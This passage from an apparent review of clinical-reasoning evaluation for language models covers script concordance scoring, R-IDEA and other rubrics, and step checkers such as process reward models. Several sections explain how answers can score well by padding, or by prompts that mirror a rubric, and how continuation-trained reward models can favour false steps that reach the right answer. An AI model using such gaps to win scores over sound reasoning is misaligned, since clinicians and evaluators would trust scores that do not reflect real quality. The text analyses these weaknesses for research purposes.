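Response style is a weaker explanation for the missing 0s. Suppose a finding is irrelevant and the ratings from −2 to +2 get 1, 3, 7, 3 and 1 votes from a panel of 15. An answer of 0 earns full credit, +1 earns 0.43 and +2 earns 0.14. Only the drop from 0.43 to 0.14 comes from the strength of the rating. The rest of the loss comes from treating an irrelevant finding as evidence, as the models did with red herrings. However, if a finding matters slightly and many doctors would round it down to 0, a model's +1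 could be more accurate than the panel's answer.

Researchers could test much of this by rescoring answers they already have. For example, they could score only direction, giving full credit to any answer on the same side of 0 as the panel's most common answer. On the calf question, +1 and +2 would then earn the same mark. If the doctors' lead over the models nearly disappeared, most of it came from matching the panel on how strong the effect was rather than on its direction.

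The three-point scale has a similar effect but keeps partial credit for minority views. It would still penalize the models' mistakes about red herrings. On the irrelevant finding, any positive answer would earn 4/7, or 0.57, while 0 would earn full credit. Because this scale raises everyone's scores, researchers would have to rescore the doctors as well and compare the gaps between doctors and models.

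Rescoring can't show whether a strong answer was right, because the panel still sets the key. For that, researchers need questions with a known likelihood ratio, the number by which a finding multiplies the odds of a disease:

likelihood ratio = (share of patients with the disease who have the finding) / (share of patients without it who have the finding)

Suppose a finding has a likelihood ratio of 2 and the chance of the disease was 20% beforehand. The odds rise from 1:4 to 2:4, so the chance should rise to 33%. A model that answers 60% is overconfident, because it has updated as if the ratio were 6. If it answers 33% and then marks +2, it has updated correctly but used the scale differently from the panel. Asking for both the percentage and the scale rating would therefore distinguish overconfidence from a different use of the scale. This would work only for diagnostic questions where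 someone has measured the ratio in similar patients.

### Emergency cases scored by distance

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a scoring rule that penalizes strong answers less. Emergency physicians wrote 194 cases from real patient notes at a large academic hospital, each with three to five possible diagnoses. New evidence arrives in stages, such as a blood result and then a scan. At each stage the model rates the effect of the evidence from −2 to +2 and ranks the diagnoses again. The set contains 787 such ratings, and physicians supplied 2,555 annotations in all.

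Two physicians rated each item independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The consensus is the only right answer, so the test drops the idea of giving credit to minority views. The two physicians had chosen exactly the same number only 52.6% of the time, which makes a single key hard to defend. However, an answer close to the key loses little, because Mehandru and colleagues measure agreement with a weighted kappa:

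κ = 1 − (average distance between the two sets of ratings) / (average distance expected by chance)

The penalty for answering +2 when the key is +1 is a quarter of the penalty for answering +2 when the key is −2. A κ of 0.67 means that the model's ratings are a third as far from the physicians' as they would be by chance.

The 2026 version of the paper tested eight models, all released between late 2024 and December 2025.

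| Model | κ | κ when given the physician's reason | Non-zero ratings | Correct final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.69 | 0.81 | 429 | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 354 | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.68 | 0.80 | 323 | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 374 | 62.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 418 | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.76 | 318 | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 0.65 | 0.76 | 737 | 64.2% |
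| Phi-4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 672 | 49.5% |

Extended reasoning made almost no difference to κ for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were each tested with and without it. McCoy's study, by contrast, found a 5-point gap between o1-preview and GPT-4o. This difference fits the idea that SCT scoring exaggerates the faults of models that choose strong ratings, although the two studies also used different models and cases. Mehandru and colleagues contrast their result with an April 2026 study in which reasoning models did better on staged cases with fixed answers. According to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, Mass General Brigham's announcement of that study, the 21 models tested still did poorly at listing possible diagnoses when information was lacking.

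The models also differ greatly in how often they use 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 418 non-zero ratings without extended reasoning and 737 with it, but κ barely changed. GPT-5.2 gave slightly fewer non-zero ratings with reasoning. So avoiding 0 is not a fixed trait of language models, or even of reasoning models. For about one in eight of its non-zero ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking did not move the diagnosis in the same direction in its own ranking. This mismatch affected 3% or less of non-zero ratings for every other model except Phi-4. A rating that doesn't match the model's own ranking is poor evidence of a strong belief, and may reflect little more than how the model habitually uses the scale.

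Response style can't explain all of the difference, because the models also differed from the physicians in their rankings, and a ranking has no extreme ratings to overuse. The two physicians' final rankings correlated at 0.77 with each other, while the models' rankings correlated at between 0.44 and 0.63 with the physicians' consensus. This is the study's best evidence that the models weighed the findings differently from doctors, but it rests on the agreement of just two physicians.

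Mehandru and colleagues also gave the models the physician's written reason at each stage, and κ rose for all eight. They take this as a sign that the models had trouble organising and updating their beliefs, and didn't just lack medical knowledge. But some of the reasons almost contain the answer. In one, the physician wrote that pulmonary embolism doesn't usually come with abdominal tenderness, "making it the least likely diagnosis". The researchers acknowledge that the reasons may work partly by pointing the model to the right diagnosis. It is more surprising that κ never rose above 0.81 with this much help. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably about numbers, as with the physiotherapists whose ratings didn't fit their own justifications.

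In the paper's results, seven of the eight models chose the right final diagnosis more often when they worked in stages than when they got all the evidence at once. GPT-5.2 Thinking, for example, was right 70.1% of the time in stages, compared with 61.9% when it got everything at once. These results cast doubt on the paper's explanation that the models' accuracy fell over successive stages because early mistakes carried forward.

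In one example, GPT-5.2 Thinking reached the right final diagnosis after adjusting the likelihoods in the wrong direction. A staged script concordance test (SCT) caught the error without anyone grading a rationale, whereas an answer key would have missed it.

### Overconfidence without a panel

Some tests of overconfidence have answers that don't depend on votes. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 clinical scores with fixed rules. One, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives two points for an earlier stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more. A total of 2 means high risk.

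Suppose a patient has had a stroke and the notes don't mention diabetes. The total is at least 2, so the risk is high whether or not the patient has diabetes. If the patient instead has only heart failure, the total could be 1 or 2 depending on whether they have diabetes, so the right answer is "unable to determine". The researchers tested each model only on scores that it had explained correctly.

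| Model | Complete information | Incomplete, but enough to decide | Incomplete, and not enough | Not enough, with step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 93% | 57% | 60% |

In 102 of the 125 errors that the researchers classified, the model had filled in the missing fact with a plausible guess. This is evidence that the models judged too early, though that criticism may be a little harsh. Doctors often leave a disease out of their notes because the patient doesn't have it, so notes that don't mention diabetes are weak evidence that the patient isn't diabetic.

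Step-by-step prompting helped here, most of all for GPT-5.2, so it doesn't generally make models answer rashly. When also told to choose "unable to determine" if uncertain, the models gave that answer more often, including in some cases where the facts were sufficient. With that prompt, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose to 86% on undecidable cases but fell to 62% on cases that were incomplete but decidable. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the prompts changed how readily the models abstained more than how well they told the cases apart. Similarly, telling a model to avoid +2 on an SCT might raise its score without changing its judgement of individual findings.

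*When Confidence Fails* (2026) found a similar problem with medical questions. The researchers made the wording of the questions increasingly uncertain. In another condition, they removed the correct option and let the models abstain. The models stayed highly confident and failed to abstain.

Large changes of mind can also be justified. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models gathered information during simulated oral exams. Those whose confidence shifted more, in either direction, tended to improve more in diagnostic accuracy. Counting +2 and −2 answers is not enough to tell such shifts from overreactions.

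Models seem to commit too readily when facts are missing, so overconfidence probably explains part of the SCT gap. But neither *ClinDet-Bench* nor *When Confidence Fails* measures how far a model should shift its judgment after a particular finding, so how much of the gap overconfidence explains is unknown. The newest models in these studies are also about a year old, and current ones may use the scale differently.

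### Models in place of the panel

Recruiting 15 specialists is slow, so some educators have tried using models as the expert panel. Hudon, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, gave 25 second-year students at the University of Montreal a practice SCT on heart and lung problems. ChatGPT-4o wrote all 32 questions. The six panel members were ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Microsoft 365 Copilot, each with and without the students' course material. Charlin, who first described the SCT, co-wrote the paper.

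Writing the questions may be the less risky part. In an earlier study, *Using ChatGPT in Psychiatry to Design Script Concordance Tests*, 102 residents and teaching physicians rated ChatGPT's cases about as highly as experts' cases. But some of the Montreal questions were poor. Four of them, on topics such as the usefulness of a chest X-ray in telling pneumonia from bronchitis, couldn't separate strong students from weak ones because every student got full credit.

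Hudon and colleagues conclude that models given course material can reliably simulate expert reasoning. Their main evidence is that these models' answers correlated with second-year students' answers at 0.64 on average, compared with 0.41 for models without the material. This is weak evidence of expertise, because the students aren't experts and had studied the same notes that the models received. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since it gives the students' average score as 22.8 out of 32, but its averages for the individual questions add up to 24.4.

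The paper acknowledges that it had no human panel for comparison. Without one, the test is circular, because ChatGPT-4o wrote the questions and also cast two of the six votes on the answers. A mistake it made in writing a question could reappear in the answer key as expert opinion. Six votes from three systems also give less independent information than votes from six doctors would. Students' scores therefore measure agreement with the models, and students may gain marks for matching whatever the models have in common.

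The scoring would be even more circular if the examinee were also a model. Suppose six models vote on the swollen calf question, with one choosing 0, one choosing +1 and four choosing +2. A model that answers +2 now gets full credit, and a doctor who answers +1 gets 0.25. If McCoy's team had used such a panel, the models' tendency to choose extreme answers could have been mistaken for expertise. But a panel of models might not favor extreme answers. In the Montreal study, the models without course material often chose the neutral answer.

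One of the Montreal questions asked how a normal oxygen level affects the hypothesis that a patient's pneumonia is severe enough to need hospital care. The students averaged 0.15 on it, so nearly all of them disagreed with the answer the models gave most often. Either the students had misunderstood something basic or the key was wrong, and only doctors who answered the question independently could settle which was true.

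## Rating written reasoning with a general rubric

An expert panel's votes and an expert's list of steps both have to be collected afresh for every case. A rubric is a set of named criteria with descriptions of what earns each score, and a general rubric is one that graders can use on any case, because its criteria describe qualities of good reasoning and not its content. One criterion might be "supports the leading diagnosis with at least two findings". R meets it with the surgery and the swollen calf, and V meets it with the low oxygen and the clear lungs, although nobody had to think of V in advance. (HealthBench's weighted criteria also form a rubric, but one specific to each conversation.)

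The drawback is that a criterion which never mentions surgery can't help a grader decide whether surgery makes a clot more or less likely.

### IDEA and Revised-IDEA

Medical teachers developed these rubrics mainly to give trainees feedback on their hospital admission notes. Baker and colleagues published IDEA in 2015 for medical students' notes. It is named after four parts of a good assessment: an interpretive summary of the case, a differential diagnosis that lists the possible diagnoses and commits to the most likely one, an explanation of why that one is most likely, and the alternatives, with reasons. Graders rate each part on a three-point scale, without descriptions of what earns each score.

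Schaye, Miller and colleagues set out to fix this in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool* (2021). Four doctors in New York rated 90 admission notes over three rounds, discussed their disagreements, and wrote descriptions for each score. The resulting tool is called Revised-IDEA, or R-IDEA.

| Domain | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0 to 4 | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course, and medical terms that condense the findings |
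| Differential diagnosis | 0 to 2 | 1 if the list or its order is only implied, or is a category such as "cardiac"; 2 if both are explicit |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 0 to 2 | 1 for one objective finding, 2 for two or more |
| Alternatives explained | 0 to 2 | The same, for at least one alternative |

A total score of at least 6 out of 10 counts as high-quality. The four doctors each gave the lowest and highest cut-off and failure rate they would accept. The team then set the cut-off by combining the averages of those answers with the scores of 252 real notes by 30 trainees. Of these notes, 53% met the cut-off.

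The trainees averaged 3.37 out of 4 for the summary but about 2.4 out of 6 for the other three domains combined. A note can score a total of 6 out of 10 with a full summary, a vague differential and one finding that supports the leading diagnosis, without explaining any alternative.

The cut-off also depends on who sets it. *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*, a small pilot study, used 7 instead of the original 6. Eight of the ten answers from the standard version of GPT-4 passed, but all ten scored at least 6.5 and would have passed with a cut-off of 6.

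### What the validation tested

Jiang and colleagues report intraclass correlations between graders for the original IDEA of 0.53 for how well students reported the case, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making. R-IDEA's was 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 0.90. Clearer descriptions probably explain some of this improvement, but the comparison overstates their benefit because R-IDEA was tested on 50 notes rated by three of the doctors who had written it, after three rounds of resolving their disagreements. When the R-IDEA team used the original IDEA on 15 notes at the start, the correlation was 0.55, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.84, which is too wide to show how much the new descriptions improved agreement.

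Schaye and colleagues also don't specify whether 0.84 is the reliability of one grader's scores or of the average of three graders' scores. If it is for the average, the formula given earlier for alpha, with k = 3, implies a reliability of about 0.64 for a single grader, the same as IDEA's for diagnostic reasoning.

In Messick's terms, the study gives validity evidence on content, response process, internal structure and consequences. For response process, it found that doctors outside the team could use the rubric after a 15-minute introduction. It has no evidence on relations to other variables, so it doesn't show that better doctors, or doctors who reach the right diagnosis, score higher. The original IDEA had a little such evidence, since students' scores correlated with their final grades in internal medicine at 0.24.

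A more serious limit for judging rationales is that the graders didn't have the patients' full charts. They rated whether a note demonstrated reasoning and were "not reviewing for accuracy", as Schaye and colleagues put it. Supervisors who use the rubric are supposed to check accuracy too, but the reliability figure covers only ratings of whether a note demonstrated reasoning.

The summary scores also weren't very consistent with the others. Cronbach's alpha was 0.53 for all four domains and 0.69 without the summary. Schaye and colleagues suggest that the other three domains may be easier to rate without clinical knowledge of the case. If so, a grader can award up to 6 of the 10 points by looking at the form of the argument. Later work is consistent with this. For *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, clinicians labelled the diagnoses, data, ranking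 words and linking words in trainees' notes to train a program to rate two of those domains. F contains most of the same kinds of words as R.

### Three notes with the same score

One sentence is too short for R-IDEA, so suppose the writers of R, V and F expand their rationales into notes. All three open with "acute breathlessness and hypoxia a few days after surgery" (hypoxia is a low oxygen level), and all three end by ordering the CT angiogram. In between they write:

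- R: "Pulmonary embolism is most likely, given the recent surgery and swollen calf. Pneumonia is less likely, as her lungs are clear."
- V: "Pulmonary embolism is most likely, as her oxygen is low and her clear lungs don't explain it. Pneumonia is less likely, as it would probably show on the film."
- F: "Pneumonia is most likely, given her low oxygen. Pulmonary embolism is less likely, given the recent surgery and swollen calf."

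A grader who follows the descriptions and doesn't check the medicine would give these scores:

| Domain | R | V | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Differential diagnosis | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Alternatives explained | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Under the general rubric, V scores as high as R, which it could not do if it were scored by overlap with R or coverage of R's steps. But F also scores as high as R, and it would score a perfect 10 if it included one more finding in support of pneumonia.

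A grader who knows that surgery and a swollen calf suggest a clot could refuse F's two points for the alternative, but F would still have 7, which is above the cut-off. F fails only if the grader also deducts points for putting the differential in the wrong order, and under the descriptions, any explicit order earns those points, even a wrong one. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* similarly criticises rubrics such as R-IDEA for not directly measuring how well a diagnosis fits the information in the case.

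### The Assessment of Reasoning Tool

The Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine designed the Assessment of Reasoning Tool (ART) for a trainee who presents a patient aloud to a teacher. It has five domains: gathering information with hypotheses in mind, summarising the problem, ranking the possible diagnoses, choosing tests that are worth their cost, and metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. The teacher rates each of the first four as minimal, partial or complete, rates metacognition on two levels, and then gives an overall rating. The tool has no pass mark because its purpose is to structure feedback.

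ART covers more than R-IDEA. Its criterion for the differential includes diagnoses too dangerous to miss, so a trainee who never mentioned a clot would lose credit even with a well-argued case for pneumonia. Because the trainee is in the room, the teacher can also ask why a swollen calf would make a clot less likely, and may find out in seconds whether F was a slip of the tongue.

Its developers planned to rate whether trainees selected the right illness scripts, but dropped this because a teacher can't identify that step by listening. Metacognition is also hard to assess from the outside. Jiang and colleagues note that these criteria work only if speakers sincerely describe their own doubts. A model could write "I may be giving the surgery too much weight" simply because careful doctors write such things.

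Evidence on agreement between graders is less encouraging for ART than for R-IDEA. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* cites a study in which trained examiners using a reconstructed version of ART reached fair-to-good reliability on the reasoning domains.

### GPT-4 and o1-preview on R-IDEA

Cabral and colleagues applied R-IDEA to language models in a 2024 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. According to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (2024), 21 attending physicians and 18 residents each worked through one of 20 cases. They received information in four stages, and wrote and justified a differential diagnosis at each stage. GPT-4 got the same instructions. Its median score was 10, compared with 9 for the attendings and 8 for the residents. However, GPT-4's answers contained incorrect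 reasoning more often than those of the residents, who had the lowest scores.

Brodeur and colleagues published a larger comparison, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, in *Science* in April 2026. It mostly tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, from 2024. *“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data* gives the number of responses with a perfect R-IDEA score.

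| Group | Perfect scores | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 of 80 | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 | 59% |
| Attending physicians | 28 of 80 | 35% |
| Residents | 16 of 72 | 22% |

Counting perfect scores makes the gap look very large. The attendings' median in Cabral's study was 9, and a doctor can drop from 10 to 9 by giving one reason against pneumonia instead of two. The full distribution of scores would better show how much the groups differed.

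This is also a ceiling effect. With 78 of 80 responses at the maximum, a better model could improve on only two of them. R-IDEA can't distinguish o1-preview from its successors, or an adequate argument from an excellent one once both have two findings in the right places. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London says he thinks the study's benchmarks in general are saturated. Although o1-preview's R-IDEA scores were nearly perfect, it did not include significantly more of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss than the physicians or GPT-4 did.

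Doctors' scores also seem to depend heavily on the circumstances in which they write. The New York trainees, writing ordinary notes on a busy ward, averaged 5.75, while the residents in Cabral's study, who were told to justify their differentials, had a median of 8. These were different people with different patients, but the instructions probably made some difference, and a low score on a real note may mean only that the doctor was in a hurry.

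### Earlier doctors and longer lists

Critics soon questioned the comparisons with doctors. An online letter to *Science*, reproduced in allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, points out that five of the six experiments compared new model runs with doctors' scores from earlier publications. The doctors' R-IDEA scores came from Cabral's study, while Brodeur's team ran the models between September 2024 and August 2025. Some graders may be more generous than others, and on R-IDEA a slightly more generous grader could turn many 9s into 10s.

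Some of the letter's concerns apply less to R-IDEA than others. In introducing the letter, allenlimd says the earlier doctors had worked on different cases, but the R-IDEA comparison seems to have used the same 20 cases, each in four stages. That makes it stronger than a comparison across different cases, although a change of graders could still affect the scores.

The letter's other main criticism concerns the study's most quoted result, that o1-preview scored 89% on decisions about managing patients while doctors scored 34%. Each case had its own rubric, which mostly added up points. The rubric for a question about a patient who was losing weight offered 19 points across 22 items and deducted none for unnecessary or wrong tests. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earned one point, as did asking whether the patient could afford enough food. In a separate experiment on choosing tests, o1-preview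 listed more than 30, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. The plan still scored 1 out of 2, meaning "helpful".

A doctor who orders only the three tests that matter can't earn many points on such a rubric, but length alone probably doesn't explain the gap. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre notes that GPT-4, working alone, scored 42% on management. GPT-4 also tends to write long answers, yet its score was much closer to the doctors' than to o1-preview's. Either o1-preview's extra length was more useful, its plans were better, or the graders had changed. The published averages aren't enough to tell which.

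R-IDEA is less open to padding, because it gives no credit for a third finding or a second explained alternative. An answer must be long enough to earn every point, but text beyond that doesn't change its score. A model can therefore add many irrelevant diagnoses to a sound argument and still score 10.

The sixth experiment compared OpenAI's o1 directly with two attending physicians, instead of with doctors tested earlier. All three gave second opinions on the same 76 emergency patients, and two other doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing who had written them. Using the records available at triage, when patients had just arrived, o1 put the correct diagnosis first for 67.1% of them, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. By the time of admission to a ward or intensive care, the figures were 81.6%, 78.9% and 69.7%, and o1's lead over the better physician had shrunk from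 nine patients to two.

Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang (2026) in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* that the result shows the models' diagnostic performance isn't just an artefact of tidy written cases. That seems fair, but the experiment graded the diagnoses and not the reasons for them, so it can't confirm the R-IDEA result.

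### Opposite headlines

Angelo (2026) reported Brodeur's results in the *Fortune* article *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*. The same spring, Mass General Brigham announced a study by Rao and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open*, under a headline that AI still lacks clinical reasoning abilities. Readers could easily conclude that one of the studies is wrong.

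Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 standard cases. Their method, PrIME-LLM, follows each case through the stages of a doctor's work, from the first list of possible diagnoses to the final diagnosis and treatment. The models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but gave an adequate first list less than 20% of the time. As Jiang and colleagues summarise it, the models tended to settle on one diagnosis while several were still open, a fault that doctors call premature closure.

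The rating depends heavily on what counts as an adequate differential. Suppose a model lists pulmonary embolism as most likely and pneumonia as less likely for the breathless patient, who does have an embolism. An answer key might include both of those diagnoses, plus a heart attack and a partly collapsed lung.

| Scoring rule | Credit for the list |
|---|---|
| The right diagnosis appears anywhere on the list | Full |
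| R-IDEA's differential domain | 2 out of 2 |
| Share of the diagnoses on the key | 2 out of 4 |
| All the diagnoses on the key | None |

Brodeur and colleagues used a version of the rule in the first row to score answers to difficult published cases. An answer got full credit if the correct diagnosis was anywhere in the differential, and the instructions set no limit on the differential's length. On 101 of these cases, o1-preview's first choice was correct 66.3% of the time and its first ten included the correct diagnosis 81.2% of the time, so the rule added about 15 points compared with counting only the first choice.

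Rao's figure of less than 20% is the share of whole differentials that met a standard, so it doesn't mean that over 80% of the individual diagnoses were wrong. Under the strictest rule in the table, a model that finds each diagnosis on a five-item key 72% of the time, independently, would produce a complete list only 19% of the time (0.72⁵). With partial credit, the same model would score 72% on average. The figure doesn't show whether doctors would do better under the same rule.

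The tasks also differed. Rao mainly compares early and late stages of the models' own work, while Brodeur mainly compares models with doctors. A model can do much worse at triage than at admission and still do better than doctors at triage, as happened in the emergency experiment. The *Science* results come mostly from one family of OpenAI models, whereas Rao's cover 21 models.

So both headlines can be true, and scoring rules could explain much of the contrast, though probably not all of it. Premature closure is a specific fault, consistent with the tendency of models in *ClinDet-Bench* to answer when the facts were insufficient. R-IDEA is poorly suited to finding it, because a response can get full marks with two ranked diagnoses and a few findings, even if the patient's symptoms have six plausible causes.

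### Fluent answers and prompts that match the rubric

Graders could try to catch fluent but unsound reasoning by scoring presentation separately from medical content. *CLExEval* does this with seven dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25: diagnostic accuracy, quality of the differential, use of evidence, depth of justification, completeness without overload, medical plausibility and communication. The graders were two licensed physicians and two senior interns, and their intraclass correlation was 0.80.

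The study tested GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a small medical model, on its 40 rare cases, then removed the most useful clues step by step. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed 95% of cases correctly with the full text and 32.5% with the fewest clues. With the fewest clues, its average score was only 0.45 for diagnostic precision but 0.88 for communication. Its score for depth of justification never fell below 0.5, even when the diagnosis was wrong. HuatuoGPT's explanations got visibly worse when it couldn't reach the correct diagnosis, which is more useful to a reader deciding whether to trust the diagnosis.

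This pattern is visible in the separate scores, but averaging them can hide it. A response with the wrong diagnosis and full marks on the other six dimensions would average 0.86, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini's overall average of 0.87. In practice, a wrong diagnosis would usually lower the plausibility score too.

*CLExEval* also shows, perhaps unintentionally, how a model can write what a rubric rewards. To get full marks for the differential, a model must systematically evaluate three to five alternatives. Both models were prompted to generate three to five possible diagnoses, evaluate each against the evidence and eliminate the unlikely ones. Only GPT-4o-mini was also told to think like a senior diagnostician and given an example of good reasoning. It scored 0.88 for its differentials and HuatuoGPT scored 0.55, by far the largest gap between them. For diagnostic accuracy, the scores were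 much closer, at 0.71 and 0.65.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the extra help because HuatuoGPT already reasons at length by design. But the unequal prompts make it hard to tell how much of the gap reflects better reasoning and how much reflects instructions that resemble the marking scheme. The same could happen with R-IDEA, which fits on one page, because anyone can tell a model to include a risk factor, a time course, two ranked diagnoses and two findings for each. Students also write to the rubric, and for them that may be part of the point, since a habit of writing down alternatives could make them consider some. With a model, a researcher could check by scoring the same cases with and without such instructions. If R-IDEA scores rise and the rate of false statements stays the same, the prompt has mainly improved the documentation.

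### A rubric written for models

In autumn 2026, the King's College London team behind the review by Jiang and colleagues put forward *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*. It draws on the medical rubrics and on tests built for language models, and has seven domains:

- factual accuracy
- the reasoning process
- diagnostic reasoning
- reasoning about the order and timing of events
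- handling of uncertainty
- safety
- communication

Graders score the applicable parts of each domain from 1 to 5. The reasoning process, for example, has separate scores for validity, coherence, efficiency and completeness.

Several of its rules address problems in the older rubrics. Graders judge a differential diagnosis by the evidence available when the model wrote it, not by the diagnosis that later proved right. They lower the efficiency score for an explanation that obscures the important content, but not for one that clarifies a real doubt, even if it makes the answer longer. If one mistake affects several scores, graders record it once and link the scores to it, so that readers don't count it as several errors.

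Because the rubric credits alternative routes, V could get full marks for completeness. F would score poorly on factual accuracy, and would get 1 or 2 for validity because its conclusion doesn't follow from its evidence. This is a clear improvement on R-IDEA, where F got 9 out of 10. But averaging can still offset a low score with higher ones. If F scored 1 for validity, 3 for coherence, 5 for efficiency and 3 for completeness, its average for the reasoning process would be 3. The proposal therefore treats the individual scores as the main result and an overall average as optional.

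Safety has a separate flag that good scores elsewhere can't cancel. Case writers must specify which actions or omissions would be dangerous and which alternatives are acceptable before they see any responses. F orders the scan, so it probably wouldn't be flagged and would be penalized only through its low validity score.

Using the rubric requires this case-specific preparation throughout. A grader following its descriptions looks for inferences that the evidence supports, but someone still has to know, or write down in advance, that surgery raises the chance of a clot.

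The researchers say they haven't yet tested whether graders using the rubric agree with each other, whether it measures what it is meant to measure, or whether it is clinically useful. The scales for timing and for matching the audience are unfinished. They describe only scores of 1, 3 and 5, so a study would have to define 2 and 4 or do without them. The researchers recommend starting with 10 to 20 cases that experts have annotated, and training the graders together before any formal experiment.

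## Checking each step without any reference

The King's College rubric needs experts to prepare each case, which isn't always possible. Reference-free evaluation scores a rationale using only the question and the rationale itself. This also seems fairer, because V can't lose marks for differing from R. But the grader, usually a program, has to judge every step using only that text and its own background knowledge.

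### Four criteria for a step

Researchers have checked steps for many different qualities, often under the same names. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of this work, sort them into four criteria:

- **Factuality:** the step's facts agree with the question or with a reliable outside source.
- **Validity:** the step contains no logical error. In a strict version it must follow from the earlier steps, and in a looser one it only has to avoid contradicting them.
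- **Coherence:** the earlier steps have supplied everything this step needs. A solution that suddenly adds 42 without saying where the 42 came from is incoherent, even if 42 is the right number.
- **Utility:** the step helps to reach the correct final answer.

A step can meet some of these and fail others, as F and V do.

| Criterion | F | V |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Fails: the surgery and the calf are in her notes, but they don't make a clot unlikely | Passes: the low oxygen and clear film are in her notes |
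| Validity | Fails: an unlikely clot is no reason to scan | Fails the strict version, because another cause is possible; passes the looser one |
| Coherence | Passes: the conclusion has a stated premise | Debatable: it never mentions that a clot can lower oxygen and leave the film clear |
| Utility | Passes: it ends in the right scan | Passes |

Both rationales would pass a check for utility alone and fail a check for strict validity. Factuality separates them most clearly, but it is the criterion that requires medical knowledge.

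Lee and Hockenmaier consider coherence the most subjective of the four. Their example is the trivial statement "A part of something is present in that something", which annotators marked as a necessary step in one dataset and as unnecessary in another. Whether V has a gap also depends on the reader. A lung specialist would fill it in without noticing, while a first-year student might not be able to follow the reasoning. There are few datasets or programs for checking coherence, partly because people disagree so much about which steps a writer may skip.

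### Entailment models

The oldest automatic method uses natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral otherwise. To check a reasoning trace, a program uses each step as the hypothesis, with the question and earlier steps as the premise. The models are usually small and need little compute. ROSCOE's contradiction detector is one of them.

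These models work best when the text states the relevant information. If the notes record clear lungs and a later step mentions pneumonia on the X-ray, even a small model should label that a contradiction. F is harder because "recent surgery" and "swollen calf" don't conflict with "embolism unlikely" unless the reader knows some medicine, so a model trained on everyday sentences would probably return neutral. It would probably do the same for V, because clear lungs and low oxygen don't guarantee that a clot needs excluding. A program using these labels would then reject both steps if it requires entailment, or accept both if it rejects only contradictions.

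Small models also struggle with long traces. One remedy is to show the model only the few earlier steps that the step being checked depends on. Lee and Hockenmaier report that this can make checking more accurate and use less compute, because it removes distracting text. It also helps a grader distinguish a bad inference from a good one that starts from an earlier mistake.

### Process reward models

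Developers who train reasoning models need to score millions of traces, which has led to a second kind of checker. *ScalePRM* (2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which read a question and a solution and judge only whether the final answer is correct, from process reward models, which judge every step. Many process reward models are language models with a small extra layer that turns their internal state into a number, so they can't explain a low score.

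What the number means depends on the training labels. For PRM800K, a well-known set of maths solutions, people judged the steps, so a model trained on it learns something close to validity. Human labels are expensive, though, and many developers replace them with a calculation. They have a language model finish the solution many times from a given step, and count how often it gets the right answer:

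step value = (continuations that reach the right answer) / (continuations sampled)

This method needs an answer key but no human judgement of the steps. It measures a step's utility, so it can reward a bad step that happens to lead to the right answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has learned that breathless surgical patients usually get a CT angiogram. Starting from F's false premise, it still orders the scan in 7 of 8 continuations, for a value of 0.88. Starting from V's true premise, it sometimes considers asthma instead and orders the scan in 6 of 8, for a value of 0.75. A process reward model trained on these values would learn to score F above V.

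Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, object that process reward models measure only whether a step could lead to a correct answer. This is true of models trained on continuations, but not of those trained on human judgements of validity. Researchers first trained models on continuations hoping that useful steps would mostly be valid. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, later work found that validity and usefulness complement each other, and that a model does much better if its training labels count a step as good only when it is both.

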